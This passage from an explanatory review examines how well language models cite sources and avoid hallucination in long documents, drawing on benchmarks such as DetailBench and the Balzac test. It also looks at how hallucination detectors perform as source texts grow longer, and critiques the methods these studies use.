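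Suppose an Irish customer asks how long the K2 warranty lasts, whether it covers limescale, who pays the postage and where to send the kettle. The evidence is on pages 9, 212, 213 and 380 of the handbook. A response cites pages 212, 213 and 380, but also page 98 about the K1 kettle and page 301 about toasters. Three of its five citations are correct, so precision is 60%. It cites three of the four relevant pages, so recall is 75%, and F1 is 66.7%. The promise of free postage in Ireland is on page 9, which the response doesn't cite, so its answer about postage may also be wrong.

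On DetailBench, Qwen2.5-7B's citation F1 fell from 48% to 39% and then 31% as the source text got longer, and its trained version's fell from 79% to 73% and then 65%. Overall, Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 of 40%, compared with 64% for GPT-4o (68% precision and 61% recall). Liu, Chong and colleagues also checked whether the quotations matched the source, exactly or in meaning. Only 58% of GPT-4o's did, so a reader could not rely on them without opening the document.

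The response could correctly cite page 212 and still wrongly give the warranty period as 12 months, so DetailBench scores details and citations separately. Scoring citations against a stored list of correct segments can also penalise a model for citing another passage that supports the claim equally well. The TREC assessors avoided this problem by judging whether each cited passage supported its sentence, but this requires new judgements for every response. Neither method can reveal an exception elsewhere in the document if the people who prepared or checked the answers missed it too.

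### How much of the effect is due to length

None of these tests changes only the length. Longer inputs in DetailBench and in Roig's collections contain more documents, and so more passages that a model could confuse. RAGTruth's prompts allowed longer summaries of longer articles, so the output could grow along with the input. The Balzac test comes closest to isolating length because the planted facts and questions can stay the same, although summarising also changes the surrounding text.

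The Balzac test also suggests that length alone does not make models invent many more answers. With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided inventing an answer 86.5% of the time on average and 86% at its maximum length. GPT-5 mini did so 74.1% and 73% of the time. Its accuracy on stated facts fell more, from 96.4% to 89%. The larger increases in invented answers in Roig's test may come partly from similar documents, which offer a plausible wrong answer to a question that has no right one. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies tested different models.

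The Balzac test and Roig's study used models from 2025 or earlier, and DetailBench's results are for models from 2024. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon could do much better on these tests, but their million-token windows don't show how reliably they use the text they accept.

### Detectors on long texts

Detectors face many of the same difficulties as the models they check. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* gives F1 scores on TRIVIA+ by the length of the source text:

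| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 characters | Over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 71.2% | 72.2% | 62.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9% | 73.2% | 50.8% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 72.5% | 70.2% | 50.4% |

Length may not be the only cause of the lower F1 on long texts. Hallucinations were much more common in responses to DROP's short passages than in responses to CovidQA's medical texts. If hallucinations are generally rarer in responses to long texts, F1 will be lower for those texts even if a detector works equally well on them.

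Some detectors cannot process the longest texts. ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal state, failed to process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ responses for this reason.

Liu, He and colleagues built a detector for longer documents, with a window of 32,000 tokens instead of the 8,000 common for small detectors. It reads the source text, question and response together and labels each token of the response as supported or hallucinated. To teach the underlying model to use distant text, they took long documents, hid words in the second half that also appeared in the first, and trained the model to fill them in. The finished detector processes 24,000 tokens in about 63 milliseconds, fast enough to check a response before the user sees it.

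One long-context test set has 337 samples, with an average length of 17,500 tokens. It was built from stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model wrote responses to these texts. Prompts were then used to insert hallucinations into half of the responses, and the inserted spans were labelled automatically.

| | 32,000-token detector | 8,000-token detector |
|---|---|---|
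| Samples cut to fit | 0% | 95% |
| Recall | 55% | 6% |
| F1 | 50% | 10% |

The longer window helps a great deal, but the detector still misses nearly half the hallucinations. Its recall and F1 imply a precision of about 46%, so more than half of what it flags is not labelled as hallucinated. Liu, He and colleagues do not specify whether these scores count tokens or whole responses. If they count responses, flagging every response would give an F1 of 66.7%, higher than the detector's.

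Liu, He and colleagues attribute the shorter-context detector's low recall to evidence missing from its input. That explanation is incomplete, because a detector without the support for a claim should flag more claims as baseless, not fewer. The response comes last in the detector's input, so shortening the input might have removed part of the response. In that case, the test would overstate the benefit of giving the detector the whole document.

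Another of their experiments raises doubts about how much of the document the longer detector uses. The underlying model could reliably retrieve a word from up to about 2,000 tokens away, but did poorly beyond 4,000. In a text of average length for this test, more than three-quarters of the words are over 4,000 tokens from the response. The longer window also made the detector somewhat worse on short texts. On RAGTruth, its F1 was 53.4% for tokens and 77.0% for responses, compared with 61.6% and 79.2% for LettuceDetect-Large.

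The inserted errors may explain how the detector found half of the hallucinations anyway. As with HaluEval, a detector can learn, without checking the source, to recognise text that a model wrote on request. The automatic labels also cover only the errors that the researchers inserted. A model answering questions about a 20,000-token report will probably make mistakes of its own, and a detector that flags one of these unlabelled mistakes loses precision.

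Inserted errors may also differ from the ones that long documents cause. A model asked to write a false statement may give a wrong date or invent an event, but it is less likely to confuse two similar clauses or to state a rule and omit an exception that appears far from it in the document. To measure how well detectors find such mix-ups and omissions, researchers would need to pay people to spend hours reading long documents and labeling ordinary responses to them.
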